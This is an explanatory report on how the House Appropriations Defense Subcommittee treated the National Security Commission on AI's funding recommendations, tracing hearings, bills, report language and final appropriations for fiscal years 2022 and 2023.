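# How House Defense Appropriators Responded to the Budget Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

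## March 2021: what the Commission asked for, and who controls the money

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was a temporary, bipartisan body that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. In its final report, published on March 1, 2021, the Commission urged Congress to raise the Pentagon's annual spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense (the Defense Subcommittee) had much of the power to act on that advice because it drafts the House version of the annual bill that funds most of the Pentagon. The Defense Subcommittee is not known to have sent the Commission a formal reply. Determining its response requires examining its bills, reports, hearings and funding tables, and separating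 its choices from those of the Senate, the armed services committees and the negotiators of the final House-Senate agreements.

### The Commission and its report

Congress created the Commission in the defense policy law for 2019. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the Commission's mandate was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The 15 members came from technology companies, universities, business and the national security agencies. Their message, according to NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, was that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

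The report is about 750 pages long. Sixteen chapters present the main conclusions, "blueprints" break them into steps, and the appendices include draft legislation and a table of recommended funding. The Commission set a goal for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning it would have the foundations in place to use AI throughout the force. According to Defense One (2021), Work argued that the military could lose its technical advantage within a decade if it did not adopt AI and other emerging technologies faster.

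### The defense requests

The *Funding Recommendation Table* in NSCAI's report (Appendix E, p. 730) gives the least detail for the largest defense request. It lists $8 billion for the Department of Defense to increase investment in AI research and development, but the column for further detail is blank. The $1.5 billion starting point and the 2025 deadline appear in contemporary accounts of the report, including *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (Marine Corps Times, 2021) and *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021).

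According to a footnote on page 739, amounts are annual and begin in fiscal year 2022 (October 1, 2021, to September 30, 2022) unless otherwise noted. Taken literally, this means the Pentagon would spend $8 billion on AI research in that first year, and *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021), from the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ, listed the whole sum under fiscal year 2022. But Work told House members that the figure was a level to reach by 2025, which is the more plausible reading.

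The Commission set no yearly targets for raising spending from $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $8 billion in fiscal year 2025. Growth at a constant rate, about 52 percent a year, would have put spending near $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2022 and $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2023. Equal yearly increases would have required about $3.1 billion and then $4.75 billion. These figures are only yardsticks, but both paths imply a steep rise in the first two budgets after the report.

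The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to commit 3.4 percent of its annual budget to science and technology, the earlier stages of research and development, though Appendix E has no line for this target. Commissioners put the existing share at about 3 percent, according to Marine Corps Times. Schmidt later wrote to a House member that the target matched recommendations from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, and the Future of Defense Task Force, a group of House members.

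The smaller defense items are easier to trace. The table below lists those that NSCAI assigned to the Pentagon alone. Amounts are annual, starting in fiscal year 2022, unless the table gives other years.

| Recommendation | Pentagon office | Amount | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and countering faked media and disinformation | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | $60–80 million | 729 |
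| AI-enabled cyber defense research | DARPA | $20 million | 729 |
| Dedicated AI Fund | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | $200 million | 730 |
| AI research and development | Whole department | $8 billion | 730 |
| Buying and integrating commercial AI for business uses | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | $100 million | 730 |
| Department-wide data sets | Chief Data Officer | $125 million | 730 |
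| Technology scouting and fellows | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | $10 million | 730 |
| New operational concepts | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | $5 million | 730 |
| Experiments through the Warfighting Lab Incentive Fund | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | $10 million | 730 |
| "Thinking Red" (studying problems as an adversary would) | Joint Warfighting Analysis Center | $2.5 million | 730 |
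| AI in logistics and maintenance | Deputy Secretary of Defense | $100 million | 731 |
| Design of a joint warfighting network | Chief Information Officer | $5 million | 731 |
| STEM Corps, for technical talent | Whole department | $5 million in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 731 |
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative | DARPA | $400 million in fiscal year 2022; $5 billion over fiscal years 2022–2026 | 734 |

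Without the $8 billion, these lines total at most $1.06 billion for fiscal year 2022, including $400 million for microelectronics. The Commission proposed the AI Fund to address what defense officials call the "valley of death", the gap in which a working prototype has no buyer inside the military. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed in 2022, was to help deploy applications across the department. The $5 million for a joint network would have paid only for defining its architecture, a task that NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* set for the end of 2021.

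Other lines concern defense less directly. The Pentagon would have shared $21.5 million for responsible-AI staff with six other agencies (page 732). The Director of National Intelligence would have received $1 billion a year for a long-term technology program (page 731), and the defense spending bill also includes much of the intelligence budget. For two of the best-known talent proposals, a new institution would have received $40 million to start a Digital Service Academy, and the White House budget office would have received $16 million for a civilian reserve corps.

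The table does not show whether the $8 billion includes the smaller research items. NSCAI described all its figures as "initial estimates".

### What counts as AI spending

Appendix E does not define AI research and development. Schmidt came closest to defining it in his written answers to the House, where he described the $8 billion as money for "core AI" and based the figure on the Commission's analysis of past Pentagon spending. Federal research reporting uses the same phrase. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, classifies investments as "Core AI" if their main emphasis is AI and as "AI Crosscut" if it is something else. It is unclear whether the Commission had that distinction in mind.

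*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that estimates of the Pentagon's research investment varied with the definitions and measures used. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related science and technology also went to work on autonomy, while less than a third of the money for autonomy research was related to AI. An analyst who counts all autonomy programs as AI will therefore reach a far larger figure than one who does not.

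CSET also traced about 80 percent of basic AI research funding to three broad programs, none with AI in its name: DARPA's and the Navy's "Defense Research Sciences" and the Air Force's "University Research Initiatives". The defense budget has no single "AI research and development" line that the Defense Subcommittee could have raised to $8 billion, so a lawmaker who wanted to follow the Commission's advice would have had to find the money program by program.

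### The separate $32 billion

News coverage often set the defense figure beside a larger one, $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026. For this larger figure, the Commission did recommend yearly amounts (page 733), starting at $2 billion for fiscal year 2022 and rising to $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and then $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. The money was to go to civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and NASA, and to a proposed National Technology Foundation, which NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* described as an independent agency and a sister to the National Science Foundation.

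Almost none of this was under the jurisdiction of the Defense Subcommittee, one of twelve subcommittees of the House Appropriations Committee. Others fund science, energy and health. The commissioners' figure of $40 billion a year combined the civilian and defense requests, and the defense appropriators were responsible for only the $8 billion. The civilian target went largely unmet. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* put non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with the $16 billion recommended for that year.

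### How defense money moves

A recommendation becomes spending only after it has passed through several hands.

1. The President sends Congress a budget request. The services and defense agencies build it over many months, and their supporting books break it into numbered lines. Most AI research money sits in the account for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E).
2. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act. An authorization sets policy, creates or changes programs and recommends funding levels, but it provides no money.
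3. The House Appropriations Committee divides the year's total among its subcommittees. Within its share, the Defense Subcommittee drafts an appropriation, the kind of law that does provide money. A committee report explains the bill, with funding tables and instructions to the Pentagon. An amount that Congress adds to a line above the request is a "program increase". The full committee and then the House vote on the bill.
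4. Senate appropriators prepare their own version, with their own additions and cuts.
5. Negotiators settle the differences. Their joint explanatory statement shows what each program received, and the House, the Senate and the President must approve the final bill. If they miss October 1, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending near the previous year's level and generally bars new programs.
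6. The White House budget office releases the money in portions, and the Pentagon's comptroller passes it on to the offices that will spend it. RDT&E money stays available for new commitments for two years.

A program can be authorized and still get no money. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, and most of the members who write appropriations do not write authorizations. Appropriators also work under a fixed total, so increasing funding for one program usually means cutting another, and they are not required to make that cut to fund an authorized amount.

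In March 2021, for example, Congress had just authorized new semiconductor programs in the CHIPS for America Act, but Peterson reported that supporters were still trying to secure the funding. Congress provided it only in August 2022, in the CHIPS and Science Act. That law also authorized further research budgets, and two years later SCSP (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that Schmidt founded, still described the act as underfunded. Appropriators do sometimes follow an authorization. For fiscal year 2021, Congress authorized $868 million for AI at the National Science Foundation, and Peterson found that appropriators allowed the agency to spend up to that amount.

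In practice, either the Pentagon could include money for the Commission's defense recommendations in its budget request, or the appropriators could add it as program increases. The defense policy law could help with either, mainly by creating a program to fund. The new administration also had a chance to act on the recommendations in its first budget, since the Commission reported before President Biden had sent that budget to Congress.

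### The hearing of March 12, 2021

Eleven days after publication, Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners, Mignon Clyburn and Gilman Louie, testified at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, one from Armed Services and one from Oversight and Reform. Neither subcommittee writes spending bills. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) warned that winning the technology competition "will be expensive" and that this was no time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets". It included the $32 billion civilian target but no dollar figure for defense research.

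According to the official transcript, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), Work asked for $8 billion a year by 2025. He called this "totally appropriate within the size of the DOD R&D budget", which he described as the largest in the department's history. The size of that budget gives some support to the idea that the Pentagon could afford the request, but the argument leaves out what it would give up. Schmidt spoke of up to $40 billion a year for defense and civilian research combined.

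Members praised the report and asked little about its total cost. Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on the Armed Services panel, spoke of "hard choices, given our limited resources". Glenn Grothman, her counterpart on the Oversight panel, expected AI to cost billions of dollars for decades and asked where the government could shrink in return. Work thought the federal workforce would shrink somewhat. Schmidt preferred steering hiring toward technical skills, saying the Commission was "really focused on the people, not the money".

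Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked the most direct question about cost, though only for the Digital Service Academy. She wanted an estimate and a comparison with cheaper options, such as expanding officer-training scholarships in technical fields. Clyburn recalled a figure of about $50,000 per student, promised to follow up on the full amount, and asked what doing nothing would cost. Work pointed to the $40 million initial investment in Appendix E and said the Commission had not calculated a yearly cost.

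Federal Budget IQ noted that nobody at the hearing asked directly about the overall funding recommendations, which the transcript confirms. It said members should view the Commission's multi-year total, more than $170 billion by its count, as "aspirational". When the chairman, James Langevin, asked which unadopted defense recommendations mattered most, neither Schmidt nor Work mentioned the $8 billion. Schmidt named talent and regulation, and Work named a steering committee, shared digital infrastructure and AI teams at the combatant commands.

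After the hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked in writing whether the Pentagon could reach the Commission's goals without moving money out of older weapons. Schmidt replied that the Commission had not identified systems to retire, which left the choice of cuts to the Pentagon and Congress. The Commission favored a standing process for retiring old systems and held that the Pentagon should divest from any platform that was too costly or ineffective to equip with AI. At the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had already raised the political difficulty that a shift away from large platforms would affect jobs in many members' districts.

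In closing, Stefanik promised to work many of the recommendations into that year's National Defense Authorization Act, as the two parties had done the year before. The House transcript records no comparable commitment to fund them.

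## Fiscal year 2022: from the House bill to the final law

President Biden's first defense budget request included $874 million labeled as AI, well below the Commission's $1.5 billion starting point. The two figures were counted differently, so the gap shows that the administration had not adopted the Commission's increase but does not prove that the Pentagon planned to cut AI research. By the Pentagon's count, appropriators would have had to add about $1.4 billion to reach even the lower fiscal year 2022 benchmark of $2.3 billion.

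The Defense Subcommittee started its review before the budget request arrived, which is normal in a new President's first year. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2022* (House Report 117-88, 2021), the subcommittee held 18 hearings and one briefing between February and May 2021 and closed the sessions that dealt with classified material. The committee's summary of the review (page 3) mostly explains that members looked for savings in delayed contracts, new programs without enough justification, money requested too early, and programs that had been slow to spend. It does not show whether anyone raised the Commission's figures.

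### The House bill

The committee released its draft of the bill, H.R. 4432, on June 29, 2021, and filed the report on July 15. The bill provided $705.9 billion, about $10 billion more than the year before but $258 million less than the President requested, so any additions to his request had to come from cuts elsewhere.

Research lost money in that exchange. The bill provided $110.4 billion for RDT&E, $1.595 billion below the request, while procurement, the account for buying weapons and equipment, rose $1.742 billion above it. The research cut fell unevenly:

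| RDT&E account | Request | House bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $12.80 billion | $13.38 billion | +$582 million |
| Navy | $22.64 billion | $20.69 billion | −$1,945 million |
| Air Force | $39.18 billion | $39.06 billion | −$122 million |
| Space Force | $11.27 billion | $10.77 billion | −$492 million |
| Defense-wide | $25.86 billion | $26.24 billion | +$382 million |
| Operational testing | $0.22 billion | $0.22 billion | none |
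| Total | $111.96 billion | $110.37 billion | −$1,595 million |

The Navy's loss was larger than the whole net cut, partly because of a destroyer that the Navy had planned but dropped from its request. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that it had reduced "multiple Navy programs" to restore $1.5 billion for the ship (page 186). It did not list those programs there, and several Navy procurement accounts also shrank, so cuts to research may have funded only part of the destroyer. The committee's reasons for restoring the ship included the harm to a "fragile" shipbuilding industry, a concern similar to one Peter Welch had raised at the March hearing.

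None of this was a cut aimed at AI. The defense-wide account, which funds DARPA and other research that serves the whole department, gained money. The research total was also $3.2 billion higher than in fiscal year 2021, according to the House Appropriations Committee's press release and summary of the draft bill, *Appropriations Committee Releases Fiscal Year 2022 Defense Funding Bill* (2021).

The Commission's target for science and technology, 3.4 percent of the defense budget, fared worse. *House Appropriations Committee Approves FY 2022 Defense Appropriations Bill*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reported that the House bill gave these accounts 9 percent more than the request but 4.8 percent less than in fiscal year 2021. These figures imply that the administration had requested a cut of nearly 13 percent and that the House appropriators restored more than half of it.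 Because the bill as a whole grew by 1.4 percent, science and technology's share of the money fell further from the Commission's target.

### AI in the House report

The committee's list of major research initiatives (pages 6–7) has 13 entries, none of them an AI program. Most are aircraft, missiles and satellites. The B-21 bomber would have received $2.87 billion, more than three times the total the request labeled as AI. The list also includes $3.48 billion for DARPA, which does some AI work, but that figure covers the entire agency.

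The June summary has no AI item either, although it lists items as small as $1 million, for renaming Army installations that honored Confederate leaders. The House Appropriations Committee stressed that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the bill's research funding. The subcommittee's chair, Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, called the overall sum "a responsible funding level" that still made important investments in modernization. Both used the Pentagon's request, rather than the Commission's advice, as their benchmark.

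HFES reported the one AI figure available for the House bill, $186.6 million in research money for the JAIC. This is a funding level, not a program increase, so it does not show whether the House added anything to the request.

The report's research chapter (pages 235–322) discusses AI in two passages, both on page 319. In one, the committee encouraged the Secretary of Defense to evaluate whether AI could help trace where software and hardware come from. It hoped this might give small businesses an affordable way to obtain the supply-chain certifications that defense contractors need. The other passage concerns intelligence analysts, who receive more satellite imagery than they can examine. The committee encouraged the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to explore commercial computer vision software, which interprets images automatically.

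Neither passage provides money, sets a deadline or mentions the Commission. The imagery passage partly resembles the Commission's proposal to spend $100 million on commercial AI, but the Commission intended that money for business uses such as administration, not for intelligence.

In these reports, the committee usually sets a due date when it "directs" an official to do something, but leaves the decision to the Pentagon when it "encourages" an official. In the passage after the two on AI, the committee provided $10 million for a pilot program in technical education and directed a Pentagon official to report on it within 120 days. Elsewhere in the research chapter, it added $10 million for small, self-contained power grids (page 254) and $7 million for digital engineering tools and training (page 320). Appropriators who wanted to start a modest AI project could use the same familiar method.

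The appropriators also had an established way to respond to a commission. On page 101, the House Appropriations Committee cited the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, also created by Congress, when it encouraged military cyber units to work with local colleges. It went further with the Independent Review Commission on Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment, which had just delivered its recommendations to the Secretary of Defense. The committee ordered a progress report within 30 days of enactment, including "the funding requirements for each effort", and added $54.5 million to the request for prevention and response (page 17). The research chapter contains no similar order for the AI Commission's recommendations, though one would have cost almost nothing and would have produced the program-by-program estimate that Appendix E lacked.

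The committee came closest to the Commission's concerns about talent when it ordered a strategy on technical education and the defense workforce (page 60). The strategy was to identify hard-to-fill jobs and recommend changes to science and engineering programs. The passage mentions neither AI nor the Commission.

The House position also includes the 66 pages of funding tables in the research chapter, which section 8006 of the bill would have required the Pentagon to follow as if they were part of the law. The tables could include program increases for AI under other names, even if the prose does not mention them. The committee put changes to classified programs in a classified annex, so the public cannot see how it treated the $1 billion a year that the Commission wanted for the Director of National Intelligence.

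### What the armed services committees did

The response was easier to see on the authorization side. James Langevin, who had chaired the March hearing, and Elise Stefanik, who had promised at that hearing to work on the recommendations, sponsored a package of amendments to the House Armed Services Committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act. According to Vote Smart's *Langevin Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a copy of Langevin's announcement, the package had 11 amendments that implemented Commission recommendations, and the committee adopted it by voice vote.

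Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA* suggests that the amendments were mainly about how the Pentagon should manage AI. Its examples were an assessment of new contracting methods and a requirement to set readiness goals. Such provisions can change what the Pentagon later asks for.

Another proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–13*, would have required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on every Commission recommendation that concerned the Pentagon and to state whether the department intended to implement each one. The reports would have gone to the "congressional defense committees", a term that includes the appropriations subcommittees on defense.

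The funding tables in the final authorization act, which Biden signed in December 2021, also added $315 million to one line for the Commission's recommendations and other activities. Because the amount included "other activities," it is impossible to tell how much was for the recommendations. The entry was evidence of support among the armed services committees, but appropriators were still free to provide all, part or none of the money.

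### The Senate draft

In October 2021, the Democratic majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee published its own draft. It treated AI as a priority in a way that the House summary had not. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported three additions:

- $500 million for a program to expand tactical uses of AI across the military services
- $100 million to recruit, retain and develop people with AI skills
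- $70 million for DARPA's work on AI, cybersecurity and data analytics

Together these came to $670 million, about three-quarters of the amount labeled as AI in the request. Adding all of it would still have left the total below the lower of the two benchmarks.

The Senate draft also came close to the Commission's recommendation for the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, DARPA's program for new kinds of microchips. Appendix E recommended $400 million for fiscal year 2022. The White House requested $330.5 million, and MeriTalk reported that the draft raised this to $410.5 million. The draft also added $230 million for "trusted and assured" microelectronics, chips that the Pentagon can be confident no one has tampered with. The Commission may have influenced these increases, but senators were also responding to a chip shortage.

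Jon Tester, the Montana Democrat who chaired the Senate's defense subcommittee, said the draft made "common-sense cuts to underperforming programs" and put technology among its priorities. The House appropriators also cut programs they considered weak or premature. The main visible difference on AI was what the two committees added.

### The March 2022 law

Congress did not finish the spending bills by October 1, the start of the fiscal year. Biden signed the final $1.5 trillion government-wide package in March 2022. Breaking Defense's *A new $200M fund could help COCOMs with AI adoption* (2022) described three AI items in the package and two related additions for cybersecurity. All five had counterparts in the Senate draft.

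| Purpose | Senate draft, October 2021 | Final law, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical uses of AI | $500 million | $200 million |
| AI talent | $100 million | $50 million |
| AI, cyber and data analytics at DARPA | $70 million | $70 million |
| Training at Cyber Command | $23 million | $23 million |
| Protecting Pentagon networks | $62 million | $62 million |

Three of the five amounts are identical, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the AI additions probably came from the Senate draft. This is an inference from the amounts and purposes, and the House tables could also have included similar increases for DARPA or the networks. The tactical AI program is much less likely to have come from the House. The House summary listed items as small as $1 million, so it would very likely have included a large new program.

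House appropriators still had to consent to the final agreement, and they accepted $320 million for the three AI items, less than half the amount in the Senate draft. The amounts do not show who wanted the reductions. House negotiators may have resisted a large new program, or both sides may have needed the money for something else.

The total is close to the $315 million in the authorization act, but the appropriators were not necessarily funding the authorized amount. The authorizers put their sum on one line, while the appropriators provided theirs for three purposes, one of which included cybersecurity and data analytics.

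### How closely the money fits the recommendations

Congress's $200 million Artificial Intelligence and Development Fund was meant to improve tactical AI at the combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. The Commission had also proposed a $200 million AI Fund, but its purpose was to carry prototypes across the "valley of death". The amount for Congress's fund was reduced from $500 million, not taken from Appendix E.

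The fund fits better with Robert Work's remarks in March 2021, when he named AI teams at the combatant commands among the most important recommendations the Pentagon had not adopted. Three months later, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which sent technical experts to all 11 commands to help them organize their data and build AI tools. The JAIC was developing common software that the commands could use to build and run their own applications. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon had completed a first round of assessments at the commands by February 2022, and the new fund was consistent with this work. Congress may have been supporting a Pentagon initiative that happened to match the Commission's recommendations, or one that the Commission had helped inspire.

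Appendix E has no line equivalent to the $50 million for talent. The Commission had spread its talent proposals over several smaller items, including $5 million for a STEM Corps and $10 million for technology scouting and fellows. The $50 million has broadly the same purpose and is more than those two items combined.

The law gave DARPA $70 million for AI, cyber and data analytics. That amount falls within the $60–80 million that the Commission recommended for the agency's research on faked media and disinformation, but the stated purpose is closer to a separate $20 million line for AI-enabled cyber defense. At most, the law funded work that partly overlapped with the Commission's advice, at an agency the Commission favored.

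The law also delayed the largest item, barring the Pentagon from using any of the $200 million until Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had briefed the congressional defense committees on an "execution plan". There was a reasonable case for the condition, because the program was new and no one had justified it in a budget request, as is usual. But it meant that the money could not yet be spent on AI when the law took effect, with nearly half the fiscal year gone.

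### One example from the final tables

The joint explanatory statement shows how selective program increases could be. Two Army lines for applied research, the stage that turns basic science into possible military uses, had very different results:

| Army research line | Request | Final agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied AI research | $15.0 million | $15.0 million | none |
| Ground technology | $56.4 million | $216.6 million | +$160.2 million |

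Appropriators gave the AI line everything the Army had asked for. But ground technology almost quadrupled, and its increase was more than ten times the size of the AI line. Appropriators were willing to go far beyond a request for early-stage research when they supported the projects.

The table records what the House and Senate agreed on, not what the Defense Subcommittee would have done alone. Some of the ground technology projects may also have used AI, since CSET found that a program's name is a poor guide to whether it funds AI. Even so, the negotiators had an AI line they could have increased, and they left it at the amount the Army had set, although the Commission had asked for a steep rise in this kind of research.

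## Fiscal year 2023: the second budget after the report

Congress had a better opportunity to raise AI spending in the fiscal year 2023 budget than in the previous one. The administration had spent a year with the Commission's advice available to it, its research request was much larger, and Congress eventually added $36 billion to total defense spending. Yet the written part of the House committee report contains only two additions specifically for AI, totaling $5.5 million.

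### The request

In March 2022, President Biden asked Congress for $130.1 billion for RDT&E, $18.1 billion more than he had requested a year earlier. The increase was more than twice the $8 billion that the Commission wanted for AI, which supports Robert Work's argument that the Pentagon could afford the recommendation.

The lower of the two benchmarks for fiscal year 2023, about $3.5 billion, equaled 2.7 percent of the research request. In the previous request, the amount labeled as AI equaled about 0.8 percent, so AI's share would have had to more than triple to reach that benchmark.

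The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2023* (House Report 117-388, 2022) gives no total for AI in the fiscal year 2023 request.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

A reorganization made comparisons with 2022 harder. In February 2022, weeks before the request, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to its *Statement for the Record* (2023), the office combined the "authorities and resources of previously separate organizations". Those organizations included the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists.

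The merger brought together two offices that the Commission had wanted to fund separately, the JAIC for commercial AI and the Chief Data Officer for department-wide data sets. Combining them had a practical rationale, since many AI systems depend on well-organized data.

The CDAO's budget is a worse measure of AI spending than the JAIC's was, because the new office also handles data and analytics. Comparing a CDAO total with the $186.6 million for the JAIC in the previous House bill would make inherited work look like growth in AI. Similarly, a cut to an old JAIC line could look like a cut to AI when the money had only moved.

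The timing adds to the problem. The Pentagon develops each request over a two-year cycle, according to the Congressional Research Service study *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023* (Towell and Keys, 2024). Most of the work on the 2023 request therefore came before the CDAO existed, and some of the office's money was probably still in its predecessors' budget lines. A fair comparison would have to follow each activity from its old line to its new one.

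### The subcommittee's hearings

The Defense Subcommittee held one hearing in January 2022, on the effects of continuing resolutions, and 18 more between March and May. None had AI in its title, although military medicine and environmental cleanup each had a hearing. The House Appropriations Committee lists no witness from the CDAO or DARPA. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would have managed the Commission's proposed AI Fund, did not testify.

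Hearing titles and witness lists do not fully show what members asked. The subcommittee closed 11 of the 19 sessions to the public, including those with the heads of Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies, and members could have raised AI with any of the military leaders who appeared. But the committee report does not link its AI decisions to any hearing, whereas its passage on ship maintenance mentions "multiple discussions with Navy officials" (page 66).

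The armed services committees gave AI more visibility. On May 18, the day Navy leaders appeared before the Defense Subcommittee, James Langevin's Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on the Pentagon's digital and AI programs. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In March 2023, CDAO head Craig Martell made his first appearance before Congress at another Armed Services hearing.

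### The House bill

The full House Appropriations Committee approved the bill, H.R. 8236, by 32 votes to 26 on June 22, 2022. The bill totaled $761.7 billion, only $2.9 million above the request, and used the subcommittee's entire share of discretionary money, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. As in 2021, adding money to one program required taking it from another.

This time the committee added $1.56 billion to the request for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), while cutting $2.6 billion from the requests for military personnel, operations and procurement.

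| RDT&E account | Request | House bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $13.71 billion | $15.00 billion | +$1,294 million |
| Navy | $24.08 billion | $25.14 billion | +$1,062 million |
| Air Force | $44.13 billion | $43.17 billion | −$960 million |
| Space Force | $15.82 billion | $15.46 billion | −$358 million |
| Defense-wide | $32.08 billion | $32.60 billion | +$522 million |
| Operational testing | $0.28 billion | $0.28 billion | none |
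| Total | $130.10 billion | $131.66 billion | +$1,560 million |

A shrinking research budget therefore cannot explain the limited attention to AI in the 2022 report. The bill would have given DARPA $4.06 billion, about 17 percent more than the previous House bill, but that figure again covered the whole agency, not just AI. The committee's list of major research initiatives (pages 6–7) grew from 13 entries to 16 but still included no AI program.

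### AI in the House report

The research chapter has one heading devoted to AI, in the Space Force section (page 234). There the committee added $5 million to develop and demonstrate a system that would manage a network of sensors automatically. The committee reasoned that such systems could keep working when parts of the network failed and could resolve conflicting readings from different sensors. This went further than the two AI passages of 2021, which only encouraged officials to explore the technology.

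The other addition was a $500,000 earmark, which is money directed to a specific recipient at a member's request. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, secured it for Prairie View A&M University to provide AI research and training for students preparing to become military officers.

The committee also added $8.5 million for the Navy to develop technology and train workers to protect autonomous systems from cyberattack (page 207). Autonomy and AI only partly overlap, so it is debatable whether this money belongs in an AI total. Even with it included, the additions total $14 million, less than 1 percent of the net increase in research.

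The report's narrative does not mention the Commission. It also does not discuss the $200 million fund that Congress had created three months earlier for AI at the combatant commands, or any successor to it. The committee did set aside $35 million for the commands to work with the U.S. Forest Service on the security effects of extreme weather (page 49).

The $14 million is a minimum, because the report's funding tables can contain other AI increases or cuts. The tables usually give only a few words of explanation for a change, such as "program increase" or "historical unobligated balances", so an AI line could gain or lose a large amount without any fuller public account.

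### Where the report overlapped with the Commission's advice

Several passages dealt with problems that the Commission had raised, usually without mentioning AI.

| Commission's recommendation | Treatment in the House report's narrative | Page |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion a year for AI research | $5 million for Space Force sensor systems, but no overall target | 234 |
| $200 million AI Fund to help prototypes reach users | $100 million for moving new technology of any kind into use, with a briefing on results | 172 |
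| Electronics Resurgence Initiative | General support for the microelectronics request, with no amount | 8 |
| $60–80 million for DARPA to detect and counter faked media and disinformation | $27.5 million more for military information operations, not for research | 84 |
| $5 million for a STEM Corps | $5 million for a different program, a fellowship for women of color in technical fields and the arts | 82 |
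| Other proposals for technical talent | A second order for overdue workforce reports | 54 |
| AI for business uses and logistics; department-wide data sets; joint network design | No passage | – |

The $100 million technology fund was the closest match to what the Commission had recommended. Congress had started it in the 2022 law to help successful prototypes and research projects become regular purchases. The Commission's AI Fund was meant to solve the same "valley of death" problem. The Pentagon requested $100 million to continue it. The House committee supported the full amount but moved it from research to procurement, which it considered better suited to getting equipment to troops quickly. AI projects could compete for this money, but none of it was reserved for them.

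The committee's order for workforce reports came with no money and achieved little. By June 2022 the administration had "failed to provide any of the reports" on hard-to-fill jobs and technical education that the committee had ordered the year before. The delay may be partly excusable because the 2022 law was three months old. The committee asked for the reports again, this time within 60 days of enactment.

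The Independent Review Commission on Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment had much more success than the AI Commission. The 2023 request included $479 million to implement its recommendations in full, and the committee approved all of it (page 17). The House committee's 2021 order for a cost estimate may have helped, but it probably helped more that appropriators only had to approve a request. To follow the AI Commission's recommendations, they would have had to choose programs and find the money themselves.

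### Caution about new technology

The committee often wanted evidence that a new system worked before providing more money for it. The Army had requested $400 million to buy the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that adds digital information to a soldier's view. Congress had already provided more than $1 billion for purchases, but the headset was still not ready for production, so the committee declined to recommend more until it had reviewed test results (page 128). It also warned the Space Force not to start more programs than it could afford. An $8 billion AI target with no list of programs would have been hard to defend by these standards.

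Members of both parties also resisted retiring existing equipment, one way to make room for new spending. The Democratic majority restored five littoral combat ships that the Navy wanted to decommission, and called the loss of such new vessels "a waste of taxpayer funds" (page 8). Kay Granger and Ken Calvert, the senior Republicans on the full committee and the Defense Subcommittee, objected to other retirements in their minority views. They supported research on new technologies, but argued that taking money from urgent needs "for a promise of future capabilities assumes too much risk." Both disputes made it harder to free money for the kind of shift the Commission wanted, although neither was about AI.

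### The December 2022 law

The full House never voted on H.R. 8236. In July, Jon Tester, chair of the Senate's defense subcommittee, introduced a more expensive bill, which did not advance either. House and Senate negotiators wrote the final version, and Biden signed it as part of a government-wide package on December 29, nearly three months into the fiscal year. Towell and Keys give the totals at each stage. Their figures for the whole bill count only discretionary money and leave out some health care payments, so they are lower than those in the House report.

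| Stage | RDT&E | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 law | $119.2 billion | $719.6 billion |
| Request, March 2022 | $130.1 billion | $752.4 billion |
| House committee bill, June 2022 | $131.7 billion | $752.4 billion |
| Senate chair's bill, July 2022 | $134.6 billion | $782.8 billion |
| Final law, December 2022 | $139.8 billion | $788.5 billion |

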